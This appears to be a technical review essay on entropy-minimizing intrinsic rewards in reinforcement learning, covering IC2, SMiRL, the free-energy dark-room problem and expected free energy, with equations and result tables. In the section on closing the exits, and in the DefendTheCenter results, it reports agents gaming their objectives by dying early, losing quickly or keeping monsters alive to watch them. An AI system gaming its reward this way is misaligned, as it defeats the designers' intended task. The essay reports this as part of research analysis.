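| Certainty | 1% | 0% | 16% | 0.92 |
| State information gain | 55% | 23% | 54% | 1.15 |
| Observation surprise (SMiRL) | 27% | 9% | 20% | 0.89 |
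| Empowerment | 46% | 0% | 22% | 0.86 |
| Random | 28% | 14% | 16% | 0.90 |
| Oracle | 91% | 46% | 96% | 0.80 |

The random policy is a surprisingly strong baseline. In the small TwoRoom it presses "tag" on about one step in six and is never far from a particle, so it locks 61% of the particles by accident. An agent that locks fewer has learned to avoid the particles or the tag button.

IC2 is the only learned agent that beats the random policy in all four worlds. In DefendTheCenter, it usually turns in one direction and shoots monsters as they come into view, killing as many as the oracle. It falls further short of the oracle in the other worlds. In the large TwoRoom, IC2 locks 58% of the particles and the oracle locks 89%. The entropy of the particles' positions is 3.13 for IC2, 3.40 for the random policy and 1.02 for the oracle. Three agents that never locked a particle all have an entropy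 of 3.32, so locking some of the particles barely changes this measure.

The information-gain agent mostly watches. In DefendTheCenter, it turns until a monster is close and then swings the view back and forth around it. It kills almost no monsters, and its reward discourages killing them. Rhinehart and colleagues plotted the reward over time in a related VizDoom scenario, and it was high when a monster appeared nearby and low after the agent shot it. In the small TwoRoom, the agent sees the particles 55% of the time and locks none of them.

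The paper describes this agent as generally not interfering with the objects, but that doesn't fit every result. The agent locks 26% of the particles in the large TwoRoom and captures the box 57% of the time, both close to the random policy's figures. Part of the box result may be a side effect of following the box closely, because standing near it can restrict its movement.

The niche-creation agent finds a quiet place even when there is no dark room. At the start of a DefendTheCenter episode, it shoots the monsters it can see, then alternates between turning left and right, which keeps its view on the area it has cleared. It has fewer monsters in view than any other agent, including the oracle. The certainty agent behaves in much the same way but kills fewer monsters, averaging 7.2 compared with 10.0 for the niche-creation agent. Both kill fewer than the random policy, so a few shots at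 the start are weak evidence that either agent has learned to control the arena.

Adding information gain to niche creation produces a much more active agent in three of the worlds. Rhinehart and colleagues conclude that this combination and IC2 both give a high degree of control over each environment, but in the game the combined agent killed no monsters and scored 1,964, below the random policy's 2,114 and IC2's 2,506. They suggest that information gain dominated the sum there, so the agent kept the monsters alive to watch them. The two rewards were simply added, which doesn't guarantee the right balance in every world.

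Neither of the earlier methods, SMiRL and empowerment, does well. SMiRL locks less than half as many particles as the random policy in both TwoRoom environments, and Rhinehart and colleagues report that it tends to hide from moving objects. The visibility figures are only weak evidence for this, since SMiRL sees about as much of the objects as the random policy. The empowerment agent locks no particles in either TwoRoom environment, though it kills slightly more monsters than the random policy.

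### The frozen box and the trapped box

An agent's reward can affect how it controls the box. The IC2 agent tends to approach the box and freeze it. The agent with the combined reward usually pins the box against a wall without freezing it, so the box bounces between the wall and the agent at every step.

The capture measure counts both outcomes. The combined agent scores 84% on it, compared with 73% for IC2. But the combined agent's box keeps moving, and the entropy of the box's position is −0.06, compared with −0.96 for IC2. Lower values mean that the box stays in a smaller area. Rhinehart and colleagues suggest that the combined agent lets the box move somewhat because this provides more information gain. They add that its training was less consistent across runs.

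They also plotted the rewards for the first 20 steps of selected episodes. When the agent only turns to look at the box, every reward except certainty stays relatively low. When the agent goes to trap the box, the niche-creation and IC2 rewards fall on the way and rise once the box is stuck, so trapping it is worthwhile only if the episode is long enough. Freezing the box keeps information gain low but makes all the other rewards high.

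These plots support the earlier argument that an agent can earn the certainty reward just by watching. Yet the trained certainty agent saw the box only 16% of the time, no more than the random policy, so it didn't learn to watch either.

### Belief entropy on its own

The certainty agent stopped fewer objects than the random policy in all four worlds. This comparison is the most direct test of belief entropy as the only objective, and it provides no evidence that the objective led the agent to both gather information and take control.

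In a second comparison, rewarding certainty also made the agent worse at control. The niche-creation reward equals the IC2 reward plus the certainty reward, so comparing those two agents shows the effect of adding a direct reward for low belief entropy. With the certainty reward added, the share of particles locked falls from 95% to 50% in the small TwoRoom and from 58% to zero in the large one. Time with the box captured falls from 73% to 39%, and kills fall from 28.2 to 10.0.

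Rhinehart and colleagues describe their results as a proof of concept for minimizing "latent state belief entropy". The phrase describes their motivation better than it describes the reward that worked, because IC2 doesn't penalize the agent for being uncertain.

However, the results don't show that the certainty reward is flawed in principle. With an exact belief, an agent hiding in TwoRoom's empty room would have high belief entropy whenever it had lost track of the particles, and finding and tagging them would reduce that entropy to zero. The trained agent saw them 1% of the time. One possible reason is that the model's latent state stopped representing particles once they were out of sight, so the agent's belief had low entropy while it hid. Another is that an agent entering the busy room becomes less certain before tagging can make it more certain, and PPO may never have learned to get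 past that stage. IC2's tolerance of uncertainty would help with this even if certainty were a good final goal.

Comparing the certainty rewards that the two agents' behavior earns under the same world model could distinguish between these explanations. If the IC2 agent's behavior earned more than the certainty agent's, the certainty agent had failed to optimize its objective. If it earned less, the objective, as the model computed it, favored hiding. The evaluation reports what happened to the objects but not how much belief entropy each agent ended up with.

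The number of runs is also small, since each average covers 150 episodes but only three independently trained agents. If IC2 and niche creation were equally good, all three IC2 agents would still beat all three niche-creation agents in a given world one time in 20. IC2 came out ahead in all four worlds, often by a wide margin, so luck is unlikely to explain that comparison. Luck could more easily explain small differences, such as the one between certainty and niche creation in DefendTheCenter.

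The choice of worlds also favors control. Both TwoRooms and OneRoomCapture3D have a button that permanently stops a moving object without penalty, so an agent needs to find each object only once. The experiments show that IC2 can learn from images to stop objects this way, but they reveal little about how it would behave if control took continuous effort or if most of the uncertainty came from things it couldn't affect.

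### Work since 2021

No one appears to have independently replicated the IC2 experiments as of late 2026. Cost is probably not the reason, since Rhinehart and colleagues produced most of their results on a desktop computer with one consumer graphics card. The closest later studies also examine how one agent can both seek out and reduce uncertainty, but they use different rewards.

Hugessen and colleagues, including IC2 co-author Glen Berseth, built an agent that uses a simple learning rule to choose, at the start of each episode, whether it is rewarded for minimizing or maximizing surprise. The rule favors the objective that produces the larger percentage difference in state entropy from a random agent, in either direction. In a world of randomly moving butterflies, an agent that always minimized surprise caught them, but in a maze it stood still. An agent that always maximized surprise found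 the maze's exit but avoided the butterflies. The adaptive agent could match the better of the two in each kind of world.

Their measure gives another way to read the IC2 results. In the small TwoRoom, the entropy of the particles' positions is 1.19 under the random policy, 0.22 under IC2 and 1.95 under information gain. The entropy differs from the random policy's by 82% under IC2 and by 64% under information gain. By this standard, the information-gain agent also has considerable control, because it keeps the particles moving by never pressing the button that would stop them.

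Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, replace the switch with a single reward. In principle, it is the information gained about the world's rules minus a penalty for random transitions:

$$G^{\theta}_t - \lambda N_t$$

$G^{\theta}_t$ is the expected information gain about the rules, $N_t$ is the process noise averaged over the rules the agent still considers possible, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The agent sees the whole state, so it has no belief entropy to reduce. The penalty applies even to random changes the agent can see. Once the agent has learned the rules, $G^{\theta}_t$ is zero and its choices depend only on the penalty.

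Furutanpey and Dustdar tested an approximation of this reward, but not IC2, on small versions of the butterfly and maze worlds, with 15 seeds. The agent caught 3.47 butterflies per episode, compared with 2.29 for random movement and 2.71 for SMiRL. They attribute the catches mainly to novelty, since each catch changed the number of butterflies left, which the agent counted as something new. The butterfly result is therefore weak evidence that the agent learned to calm the world. In the maze, the agent reached the exit in 79% of episodes at its best, while SMiRL almost never did. An ordinary curiosity method caught 3.26 butterflies per episode and had a best maze score of 100%.

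A third study, *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026), keeps the hidden state but avoids learned models. It places an agent in a five-by-five grid with food sources in opposite corners. Each source may be full or empty, and the agent can tell which only by standing on it. The agent updates its belief with Bayes' rule and follows a policy computed by dynamic programming over a grid of possible beliefs. Agents using active inference or empowerment mostly stay around one source, while an agent that maximizes the variety of its future actions moves between the two.

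None of those agents receives the certainty reward, but in a very small TwoRoom, dynamic programming could find the best policy for it. This would avoid the need for a learned model that might lose information about the particles, or a training process that might never reach them.

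## Minimizing the entropy of observations instead

An agent can minimize the entropy of its observations without a world model by keeping a tally of what it has seen and preferring more of the same. Berseth, Geng and colleagues introduced this approach as surprise-minimizing reinforcement learning (SMiRL) in 2019, and a conference version followed in 2021. Rhinehart and colleagues built on it when they designed IC2. The theory in *SMiRL* assumes that the agent sees the whole state. Under this assumption, the entropy of observations and the entropy of the world are the same.

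### How SMiRL works

At each step, the agent fits a probability density $p_\theta$ to the states it has seen so far in the episode. Its reward for the next state is the logarithm of the probability that this density gives it:

$$r_t = \log p_{\theta_{t-1}}(s_t)$$

The negative of this reward is the agent's surprise. Average surprise is at least the entropy of the states, and the two are equal when the density fits perfectly. An agent that reduces its surprise therefore lowers an upper bound on state entropy. When the state is visible, the reward is almost the same as niche creation, because the agent's belief puts all its weight on one state.

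In Tetris, the density consists of one number per cell of the board, the share of past steps in which that cell was full. If a cell has been full 10% of the time, finding it empty gives the agent 0.15 bits of surprise, and finding it full gives 3.32 bits. The agent minimizes surprise by keeping the usually empty cells empty, which requires clearing rows.

The same board can be familiar in one episode and unfamiliar in another, so the reward depends on history. Berseth and colleagues address this by giving the policy the density's parameters and the step number along with the current state. The reward is then a fixed function of the policy's inputs, as standard reinforcement-learning algorithms require. The added inputs also let the agent plan to change its own density, accepting unfamiliar states for a while to reach a place that will soon become familiar.

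### Tetris, Doom and a robot on a cliff

The Tetris board was 4 cells by 10, with pieces made of three squares. After 3,000 rounds of training, the SMiRL agent played almost perfectly and never lost, matching an agent trained on the game's own penalty for losing. Two novelty-seeking methods got worse with training because they piled up increasingly varied patterns of blocks instead of clearing them. In two scenarios from *Doom*, the SMiRL agent learned to dodge fireballs. These results are averages over six random seeds.

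Berseth and colleagues also trained a simulated two-legged robot, with 12 seeds per task. In one task, the robot starts at the edge of a cliff, moving forward at 1 meter per second. With SMiRL, it learned to brace itself against the ground. In another, it stands on a pedestal while random forces push it and boxes fly at it. SMiRL reduced falls in both tasks, while the novelty-seeking methods made the robot jump off. On a treadmill, SMiRL alone didn't find a good walking gait, but with an added novelty bonus the robot learned one and stayed on longer. The two rewards can work together because the bonus measures novelty against everything seen in training, whereas SMiRL measures surprise within one episode.

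Berseth and colleagues expected SMiRL to help only where disorder arrives whether or not the agent does anything. To check for this, they estimated the state entropy reached by a random policy, a novelty-seeking one and SMiRL, over three seeds. The scales differ between games, so only comparisons within a row mean much:

| Game | Random | Novelty-seeking | SMiRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 17.1 | 18.6 | 5.2 |
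| Doom, TakeCover | −5.9 | −4.7 | −13.2 |
| Doom, DefendTheLine | 19.9 | 19.6 | −23.4 |
| Assault | 181.8 | 193.1 | 124.9 |
| Gravitar | 167.8 | 198.6 | 141.3 |
| Berzerk | 180.0 | 197.2 | 177.1 |
| River Raid | 269.1 | 264.4 | 274.9 |

In Tetris, acting at random produces nearly as much disorder as seeking it out, and reducing disorder takes skill. In Berzerk, a random player sees little more variety than SMiRL does, so SMiRL has hardly anything to learn. In River Raid, SMiRL did worse than a random player at its own objective.

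### Closing the exits

The agents also found unintended ways to keep entropy low. In *Doom* they learned to die as soon as possible, because each new life starts in much the same state as the last. Berseth and colleagues had to make the player invulnerable during training. In *Tetris*, an agent could also keep entropy low by stacking its pieces in a single tower and losing quickly, so the team let the episode and the density continue after the board reset.

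Tetris suits the objective very well because the density covers the entire board, new pieces keep arriving, and no action takes the board out of view. The agent can therefore keep its observations familiar only by keeping the board in order. The *Doom* scenarios come fairly close to this, although their "state" is a shrunken image of the player's view.

In HauntedHouse, one of the test worlds, enemies chase an agent that sees only its surroundings. On the far side is a room that the enemies can't enter, but the doors on the way to it move between episodes. SMiRL alone explored too little to reach the room. With a bonus for visiting new places, the agent learned to search for the doors, accepting more surprise early on in return for much less later. The enemies remain just as active outside the room. Berseth and colleagues count this as a success, which it is for an agent being chased. Rhinehart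 and colleagues, however, counted it as a failure when the SMiRL agent hid in the empty room of TwoRoom, which has nearly the same layout.

### A blank wall

The chain rule of entropy shows what changes when the agent sees only part of the state. Pick a step at random from a long run, and let $s$ be the hidden state at that step and $o$ the observation. Then $H(s)$ is the visitation entropy and $H(o)$ the observation entropy. Writing their joint entropy in both orders gives:

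$$H(s) + H(o \mid s) = H(s, o) = H(o) + H(s \mid o)$$

$$H(s) - H(o) = H(s \mid o) - H(o \mid s)$$

The two terms on the right measure different kinds of sensor failure. $H(s \mid o)$ is the uncertainty about the world that remains after a single observation, and it makes the world look more orderly than it is. $H(o \mid s)$ is sensor noise, which makes the world look more disordered.

Suppose there are two lamps on one wall of a room, each switching at random and on half the time. The opposite wall is blank. In bits:

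| What the agent does | $H(o)$ | $H(s \mid o)$ | $H(o \mid s)$ | $H(s)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces the lamps | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Faces the blank wall | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Turns both lamps off, clamps them and watches | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Does the same, but its camera blanks half the pictures at random | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

An agent facing the wall has zero observation entropy, the lowest possible, while the lamps keep switching behind it. Clamping the lamps can at best match that score in the long run. Over a limited time it scores worse, because the agent first has to turn round and look at some unpredictable lamps. With the faulty camera, the agent prefers the wall even to a perfectly ordered room.

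In these four cases, $H(s \mid o)$ equals the average belief entropy, though in general belief entropy can be lower because a belief also draws on earlier observations. Here, the certainty reward therefore penalizes exactly the term that observation entropy leaves out. If the agent can only choose where to look, the two objectives lead to opposite choices, with the certainty agent watching the lamps and the agent that minimizes observation entropy watching the wall.

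### The dark room

Critics of the free-energy principle had raised much the same objection about animals. The principle holds that living things act to keep their sensory surprise low, using free energy as an upper bound on surprise that they can compute. The critics asked why every animal doesn't find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing is less surprising. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) discussed this objection in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, written as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher.

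Thornton, the theorist, presents the problem as a dilemma. If surprise depends only on how often each sensation occurs, the theory predicts that animals will seek out the least stimulating place they can find. If it depends on the animal's own interpretation of the world, almost any behavior can count as reducing surprise. He imagines four camera robots at a football match, all minimizing surprise, and each sees a patch of pink. The first crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the patch's edge. The second, whose model predicts images made of blobs, does nothing. The third, whose model predicts fine texture, wanders off until it finds a tartan flag. The fourth recognizes that there is an elephant on the pitch and runs away.

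Friston, the physicist, accepts that surprise is relative to a model and says that this solves the problem. A creature whose model expects a rich environment will find a dark room very surprising, and leave. Cave-dwelling animals do stay in the dark, because evolution has equipped them to expect it. In symbols, if $p$ is the distribution of observations that the agent receives and $q$ is the distribution that its model expects, average surprise is:

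$$-\sum_o p(o)\log_2 q(o) = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The dark room makes the first term zero, but not the second. Suppose a model assigns darkness a probability of 1% and divides the rest equally among twenty lit scenes. Sitting in the dark produces 6.64 bits of surprise per step, while moving around so that every scene turns up as often as the model predicts produces an average of 4.36.

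So the reply does get the agent to leave the dark, but it doesn't keep the agent moving. Staring at one of the lit scenes forever gives an average surprise of 4.34 bits, slightly less than moving around, because average surprise under a fixed $q$ is always lowest when the agent sees only the most likely observation. To keep the agent moving, the model has to give high probability to varied sequences of scenes, not just to varied scenes. Friston makes a similar point in the dialogue, where he writes that models of a changing world must themselves include wandering.

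This defense doesn't work for SMiRL, because its agent has no built-in expectations. The density it learns starts afresh in each episode and fits whatever the agent sees, so after an hour in the dark the agent expects darkness. The divergence then shrinks away, leaving only observation entropy, which is the first half of Thornton's dilemma. Berseth and colleagues note this contrast with active inference, where many methods encode the task as a prior. They also tried adding a prior by initializing the Tetris density with a picture of a checkerboard. The picture effectively served as a goal, and the agent arranged its blocks to imitate it.

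### Predictions that look like desires

Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, revived the objection against predictive processing, a family of theories in which the mind's core aim is to minimize errors in its predictions. They argue that hunger doesn't answer the objection, because someone lying in a dark room can predict it perfectly well. They agree that a prediction such as "I don't linger in dark rooms" would make a person leave. But they think this explanation is either false, since it isn't obvious that people make such predictions, or so flexible that it could explain anything. They compare it to B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing, which Noam Chomsky attacked as empty.

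Two groups replied in the same journal. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, say that a brain's predictions must be optimistic. The body keeps expecting a healthy blood-sugar level during a famine, and the gap between the expected and actual levels drives it to look for food. Whether an agent acts or revises its prediction depends on how confident it is in that prediction. They call the theory testable because once someone has specified an organism, its niche and its initial expectations, everything else should follow from minimizing long-term prediction error.

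Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, rely on foresight instead. An agent that wants low surprise over a long period must first learn about its world, so it leaves the room and temporarily accepts more error. They formalize this as expected free energy, and they say its reward for information gain follows from the mathematics of planning ahead and isn't an extra. Even so, this term rewards learning about what causes the sensations, which observation entropy alone doesn't do.

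Sun and Firestone (2020), in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, answer the first group by imagining a room with a thermostat and a drip that supplies the right electrolytes. Every bodily expectation would come true there, yet people would still want to leave. Optimistic predictions could also cover friends and hikes, but then what counts as optimistic depends on what the person already wants, and the theory was supposed to do without desires. They also point out that people often predict things they don't want. Someone who expects to drink too much on a night out may bring less cash, whereas a mind that acts to fulfill its predictions should drink more. Against the second group, they object that "long-term" could mean a day, a lifetime or the history of a species.

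I think it matters a lot here what the theory is for.

Surprise minimization does not seem to explain human motivation on its own. Clark (2018), who later co-wrote the reply about optimism, had already argued that a solution must go beyond simple information-theoretic imperatives and include species-specific structure, information-seeking and culture. The circularity is harmless for a robot's designer, who can write in any expectations they like. But those expectations then serve as a task reward, so the objective is no longer intrinsic and no longer just to minimize entropy.

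### Does calm input mean a calm world?

*Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* makes a stronger claim about hidden states. It notes that an agent can't minimize their entropy directly, because it has no access to them, but says that the agent can do so indirectly, because the action that minimizes sensory entropy also minimizes hidden-state entropy.

The blank wall is a counterexample unless some further condition rules it out. *Embodied inference and spatial cognition* states one: minimizing sensory entropy is sufficient if sensations leave little uncertainty about the hidden states. This is correct, and it follows from the identity. Sensor noise can't be negative, so

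$$H(s) \le H(o) + H(s \mid o)$$

and if the last term is small, low observation entropy guarantees low state entropy. The trouble is that the last term depends on what the agent does. It is zero while the agent faces the lamps and 2 bits once it turns to the wall. A designer could check the condition on an untrained agent, find that it holds, and then watch training break it, because turning away is what the objective rewards.

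Rhinehart and colleagues object to an earlier proof by Friston and others because it assumes a diffeomorphism between states and observations, meaning a smooth one-to-one map whose inverse is also smooth. With such a map, an agent could work out the entire state of the world from a single observation. An agent with a limited field of view can't do that, because everything outside its view could change without affecting the observation.

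If the sensor is noiseless but several states produce the same observation, then $H(o \mid s) = 0$ and $H(o) = H(s) - H(s \mid o)$. Observation entropy is therefore a lower bound on state entropy, so minimizing it need not reduce state entropy.

Even when the map from states to observations is invertible, minimizing the entropy of observations can fail to minimize the entropy of states if the quantities are continuous, because entropy then depends on scale. Suppose a ball swings from side to side, and a perfectly sharp camera at distance $d$ records its position as $x/d$. The agent can recover $x$ exactly from the image at any distance. But backing away from 1 meter to 8 meters lowers the entropy of the image position by 3 bits, while the ball swings as widely as before. The entropies of observations and states rise and fall together only if the map's average stretching or shrinking is the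 same whatever the agent does.

### When observations are good enough

Zamboni and colleagues studied how well observation entropy can stand in for state entropy, though for agents that maximize it. Their information bound, in the present notation, is:

$$H(s) \ge H(o) - H(o \mid s)$$

This bound is the identity with $H(s \mid o)$ left out, which is valid because that term is never negative. The bound is useful for an explorer, because if its observations vary more than sensor noise can account for, it must be visiting varied states. For an agent facing the blank wall, the bound implies only that the lamps' entropy is at least zero.

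A minimizer needs an upper limit instead. The paper gives one, in which $H(s) - H(o)$ is at most the logarithm of the observation matrix's largest singular value, a measure of how much the matrix can stretch a vector. But this limit fails in the case that matters here. The two lamps have four equally likely states, and at the wall all four give the same observation. The matrix is then a column of four ones, with a singular value of 2, so the limit would be 1 bit, but the true difference is 2 bits.

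The paper's experiments used small grid worlds, with 16 runs each. When the sensor was fairly reliable, agents that maximized observation entropy covered the true states almost as well as an agent that could see them. With a noisier sensor, they fell well short. In a third world, where one block of observations was nearly exact and another was close to random, a penalty on unreliable observations steered the agent toward the reliable ones and narrowed the gap. The penalty requires the designer to know the observation rule, but not how the world changes.

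Noise is the main danger for those agents, because it looks like variety. A minimizer already avoids noise, but it can lower its observation entropy by looking away from whatever varies. The corresponding correction would be to add $H(s \mid o)$ to the objective, which gives the joint entropy $H(s, o)$. Facing the wall then scores 2 bits, no better than facing the lamps, and clamping the lamps scores zero. However, to compute the extra term, the agent again needs a model of which hidden states could lie behind each observation.

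Observation entropy needs no correction if $H(s \mid o) - H(o \mid s)$ is the same for every policy the agent might adopt, because it then ranks those policies exactly as state entropy does. The difference is always zero in Tetris, but any constant would work. For example, an independent lamp in a locked room next door would add 1 bit to $H(s \mid o)$ whatever the agent did, so the ranking would stay the same. The condition usually fails because the agent can point a sensor or go somewhere it sees less.

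### Less to get wrong

Where the condition holds, or nearly holds, the simpler objective is easier to use because the agent can compute its reward from what its sensors receive, without learning transition or observation rules. Zamboni and colleagues make the same case for exploration, where the objective avoids the computational difficulty of planning in a POMDP, lets the policy react to the current observation alone, and works with existing methods for visible states without changes. SMiRL also needs a summary of the episode so far, but on the Tetris board that is only 40 probabilities and a step count.

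An observation-based agent also can't score well by losing an object from its world model, as the certainty agent may have done in TwoRoom, because its reward doesn't depend on objects it can't see. In some experiments, Berseth and colleagues did add a network that learns to compress each state into a short code, and this sped up learning in several tasks. The reward drifted during training because the code kept changing, but they found that this didn't hurt the results.

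The IC2 experiments give some support to the simpler approach. Although SMiRL and the certainty agent both did worse than the random policy, SMiRL stopped more objects than the certainty agent in all four worlds. This suggests that minimizing the right quantity, belief entropy, can work less well than minimizing the entropy of observations if the agent has to learn the belief.

Another option is to keep the objective and change the sensor. Berseth and colleagues suggest that designers could specify tasks by choosing what the agent observes. A ceiling camera covering both rooms of TwoRoom would show the particles wherever the agent went, so minimizing observation entropy would reward stopping them.

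## The information term in expected free energy

Expected free energy includes a term, absent from observation entropy, that rewards an agent for learning which hidden states produced its observations. An agent that minimizes expected free energy therefore seeks this information as well as the observations it prefers. Seth and colleagues used this term to explain why an animal would leave a dark room. However, the term rewards the agent for becoming more certain rather than for being certain, so it can give the agent a reason to scramble something whose state it already knows.

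### Preferences, information, risk and ambiguity

An active-inference agent represents its goals as a probability distribution over observations, $C(o)$. A robot that should stay charged, for example, gives a high probability to readings of a full battery. To evaluate an action $a$, the agent computes the predicted belief $\bar b(s)$. Then, for each observation $o$ that might follow, it computes the probability $q(o)$ of receiving it and the updated belief $b^o(s)$ that would result. In this notation, the definition that Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, examine is

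$$\mathrm{EFE}(a) = \mathbb{E}_{s,o}\Big[\log \bar b(s) - \log\big(C(o)\, b^{o}(s)\big)\Big]$$

The average runs over all the states and observations that the agent predicts. The product $C(o)\,b^o(s)$ is a biased model of the future, in which preferred observations are common but each one still means what it normally means. Separating the logarithm of the product and grouping the two beliefs gives the first split:

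$$\mathrm{EFE}(a) = \underbrace{-\mathbb{E}_{o}[\log C(o)]}_{\text{unpreferred outcomes}} \; - \; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{o}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b^{o}\,\|\,\bar b)\big]}_{\text{information gain}}$$

The agent tries to minimize expected free energy, so it favors actions that lead to preferred observations and actions that are likely to change its belief. To compare longer plans, it adds up the expected free energy of each step.

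Bayes' rule gives the second split. The ratio $b^o(s)/\bar b(s)$ equals $O(o \mid s)/q(o)$, and substituting one for the other gives

$$\mathrm{EFE}(a) = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,C)}_{\text{risk}} \; + \; \underbrace{\sum_s \bar b(s)\, H\big(O(\cdot \mid s)\big)}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

Risk measures how far the predicted observations are from the preferred ones. Ambiguity is the average randomness of the sensor, which is zero if any given state always produces the same reading.

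It is tempting to treat low ambiguity as another name for high information gain, since clear readings seem to be what an agent needs in order to learn. But information gain equals the entropy of the predicted readings minus ambiguity, so it also requires that the agent can't tell in advance which reading it will get. These are the figures for one look at a lamp, in bits:

| Lamp | Sensor | Entropy of readings | Ambiguity | Information gain |
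|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely on or off | Perfect | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Equally likely on or off | Right 90% of the time | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| Equally likely on or off | Always reads "off" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Known to be on | Perfect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Known to be on | Right 90% of the time | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 |

A stuck sensor has zero ambiguity, and so does a perfect sensor pointed at a lamp whose state the agent already knows. An agent that minimized only ambiguity would accept either, though neither provides information. The risk term in the full objective corrects this. If the agent prefers all readings equally, risk is low when readings are varied, and risk plus ambiguity equals a constant minus information gain.

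### Tossing a coin to have something to learn

Suppose an agent knows that a lamp is on and has a sensor that is right 90% of the time. It has no preference between readings. Before it reads the sensor, it can either leave the lamp alone or set the lamp by tossing a coin whose result it doesn't see.

| What the agent does | Entropy before looking | Information gain | Entropy after looking | Expected free energy |
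|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the lamp alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Randomizes the lamp | 1 | 0.531 | 0.469 | 0.469 |

Randomizing the lamp has the lower expected free energy, so the agent tosses the coin. It gains 0.531 bits of information but ends up with 0.469 bits of uncertainty that it didn't have before. The certainty reward ranks the two actions in the opposite order.

After one look, the agent is 90% sure of the lamp's state. Looking again would provide only 0.211 bits, but tossing the coin again before looking would provide 0.531. If the agent plans one step at a time, it therefore tosses the coin at every step and never gets below 0.469 bits of uncertainty. This is a simple case in which maximizing information gain doesn't minimize uncertainty. Even with a perfect sensor, the agent still has an incentive to randomize the lamp before each look, because doing so gains it a full bit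 every time, though it is then certain of the lamp's state after each look.

### Where control comes from

An agent with flat preferences has no reason to hold the lamp still, because it can learn nothing more from a lamp that can't change. This suggests that active-inference agents that keep their surroundings in order do so because of their preferences.

The lamp provides a way to test this. Let $c$ be the probability that the agent's preferences assign to the reading "on". With the 90% sensor, leaving the lamp alone produces "on" readings 90% of the time, and randomizing it produces them 50% of the time. Leaving it alone gives the lower expected free energy if

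$$0.4\,\log_2\frac{c}{1-c} > 0.531$$

which requires $c$ to be above 0.72. Below that, the agent likes "on" readings but likes learning something more.

Now suppose the lamp flips with probability 0.2 per step unless the agent clamps it, and the agent knows that it is on. Without the clamp, the next look gives an "on" reading with probability 0.74 and provides 0.358 bits of information. Clamping raises that probability to 0.9 but reduces the information gain to zero, so the agent should clamp the lamp only if $c$ is above 0.82. Preferences can produce control here, but only when they outweigh the information term, which favors leaving the lamp unclamped.

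However, the information term alone can also motivate these agents to intervene, as it does with the coin toss. It can also lead an agent to move something closer to a good sensor, as in Corva's example of a sensor that gets noisier with distance. In a linear system with Gaussian noise where actions only add to the state and the sensor is equally good everywhere, the term motivates no action. So the information term can give an agent a reason to control where something is, if that improves its readings, but the reason to keep it calm has to come from preferences. An agent with the certainty reward needs no such preference, because calming the lamp can reduce its uncertainty directly.

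### Rewards that depend on the belief

In an ordinary POMDP, the reward depends on the hidden state and the action, so the expected reward is a weighted average over the agent's belief. Such a reward can't favor certainty as such. If it pays 1 when the lamp is on and 1 when the lamp is off, it also pays 1 to an agent that has no idea which. Araya-López and colleagues' 2010 extension, now called a ρ-POMDP, adds a term $\rho$ that can depend on the belief in other ways:

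$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\sum_t \gamma^t\big[R(s_t, a_t) + \rho(b_t)\big]$$

The certainty reward is the case where $R$ is zero and $\rho$ is minus the belief entropy.

Planning is easier if $\rho$ is convex, meaning that its value for a mixture of two beliefs is never higher than the average of its values for each. Negative entropy is convex. For example, being sure that the lamp is on or sure that it is off scores 0, while the fifty-fifty mixture scores −1. An observation splits the predicted belief into several possible updated beliefs that average out to it, so free information never lowers the expected reward under a convex $\rho$.

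Convexity also lets planners reuse existing algorithms. Standard POMDP solvers represent the value of a belief as the highest of many linear functions. A convex curve never falls below its tangents, so a solver can approximate a curved $\rho$ with a set of tangents, each of which works like an ordinary reward. For one lamp, tangents to negative entropy at beliefs of 50% and 90% give an estimate of −1 at 70%, where the true value is −0.88. Adding a tangent at 70% removes that error, and more tangents reduce the errors elsewhere.

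### A fixed weight of one

A designer who adds information gain to a task reward has to decide how much it should count. Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, argue that active inference settles this. They begin with problems in which an agent makes any number of observations and then commits to an answer. Observation $k$ costs $c_k$ and provides expected information $I_k(b)$, and answer $i$ earns $R_i$. Reversing the sign of expected free energy gives these values:

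$$
\begin{aligned}
V(\text{observe}_k, b) &= -c_k + I_k(b) + \mathbb{E}_o\big[\max_a V(a, b^{o})\big] \\
V(\text{commit}_i, b) &= \mathbb{E}_b[R_i]
\end{aligned}
$$

This is exactly the planning equation of a ρ-POMDP in which $\rho$ is the information gain of the chosen observation, with a weight of 1. The equivalence holds for a finite horizon without discounting. Cooper and Velasquez say the weight follows from the mathematics, because both parts of expected free energy are measured in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms.

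They extend the proof to problems where the agent also moves around, as long as neither moving nor observing changes the hidden state. A CT scan qualifies, but a biopsy doesn't, and neither does tracking a moving animal. This restriction matters a lot, because it excludes both process noise and merging. The information gains then add up to the initial belief entropy minus the final one, so the agent is really maximizing

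$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{task reward} - H(b_{\text{final}})\big]$$

Within this class, seeking information is the same as seeking final certainty, and the agent cannot randomize a lamp. The rewriting also solves a technical problem, because negative final entropy is convex in the belief while information gain is not. For a perfect sensor, information gain equals the belief entropy, which peaks at the uniform belief.

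The information term has a weight of 1, but the designer still effectively sets its weight by choosing the units of the reward. Cooper and Velasquez use task rewards directly as nats, so a payoff of 10 points counts as 10 nats. Recording the same payoffs in cents instead of dollars would make the numbers 100 times larger, and information would count for a hundredth as much relative to reward. An agent that only maximized reward would behave the same either way.

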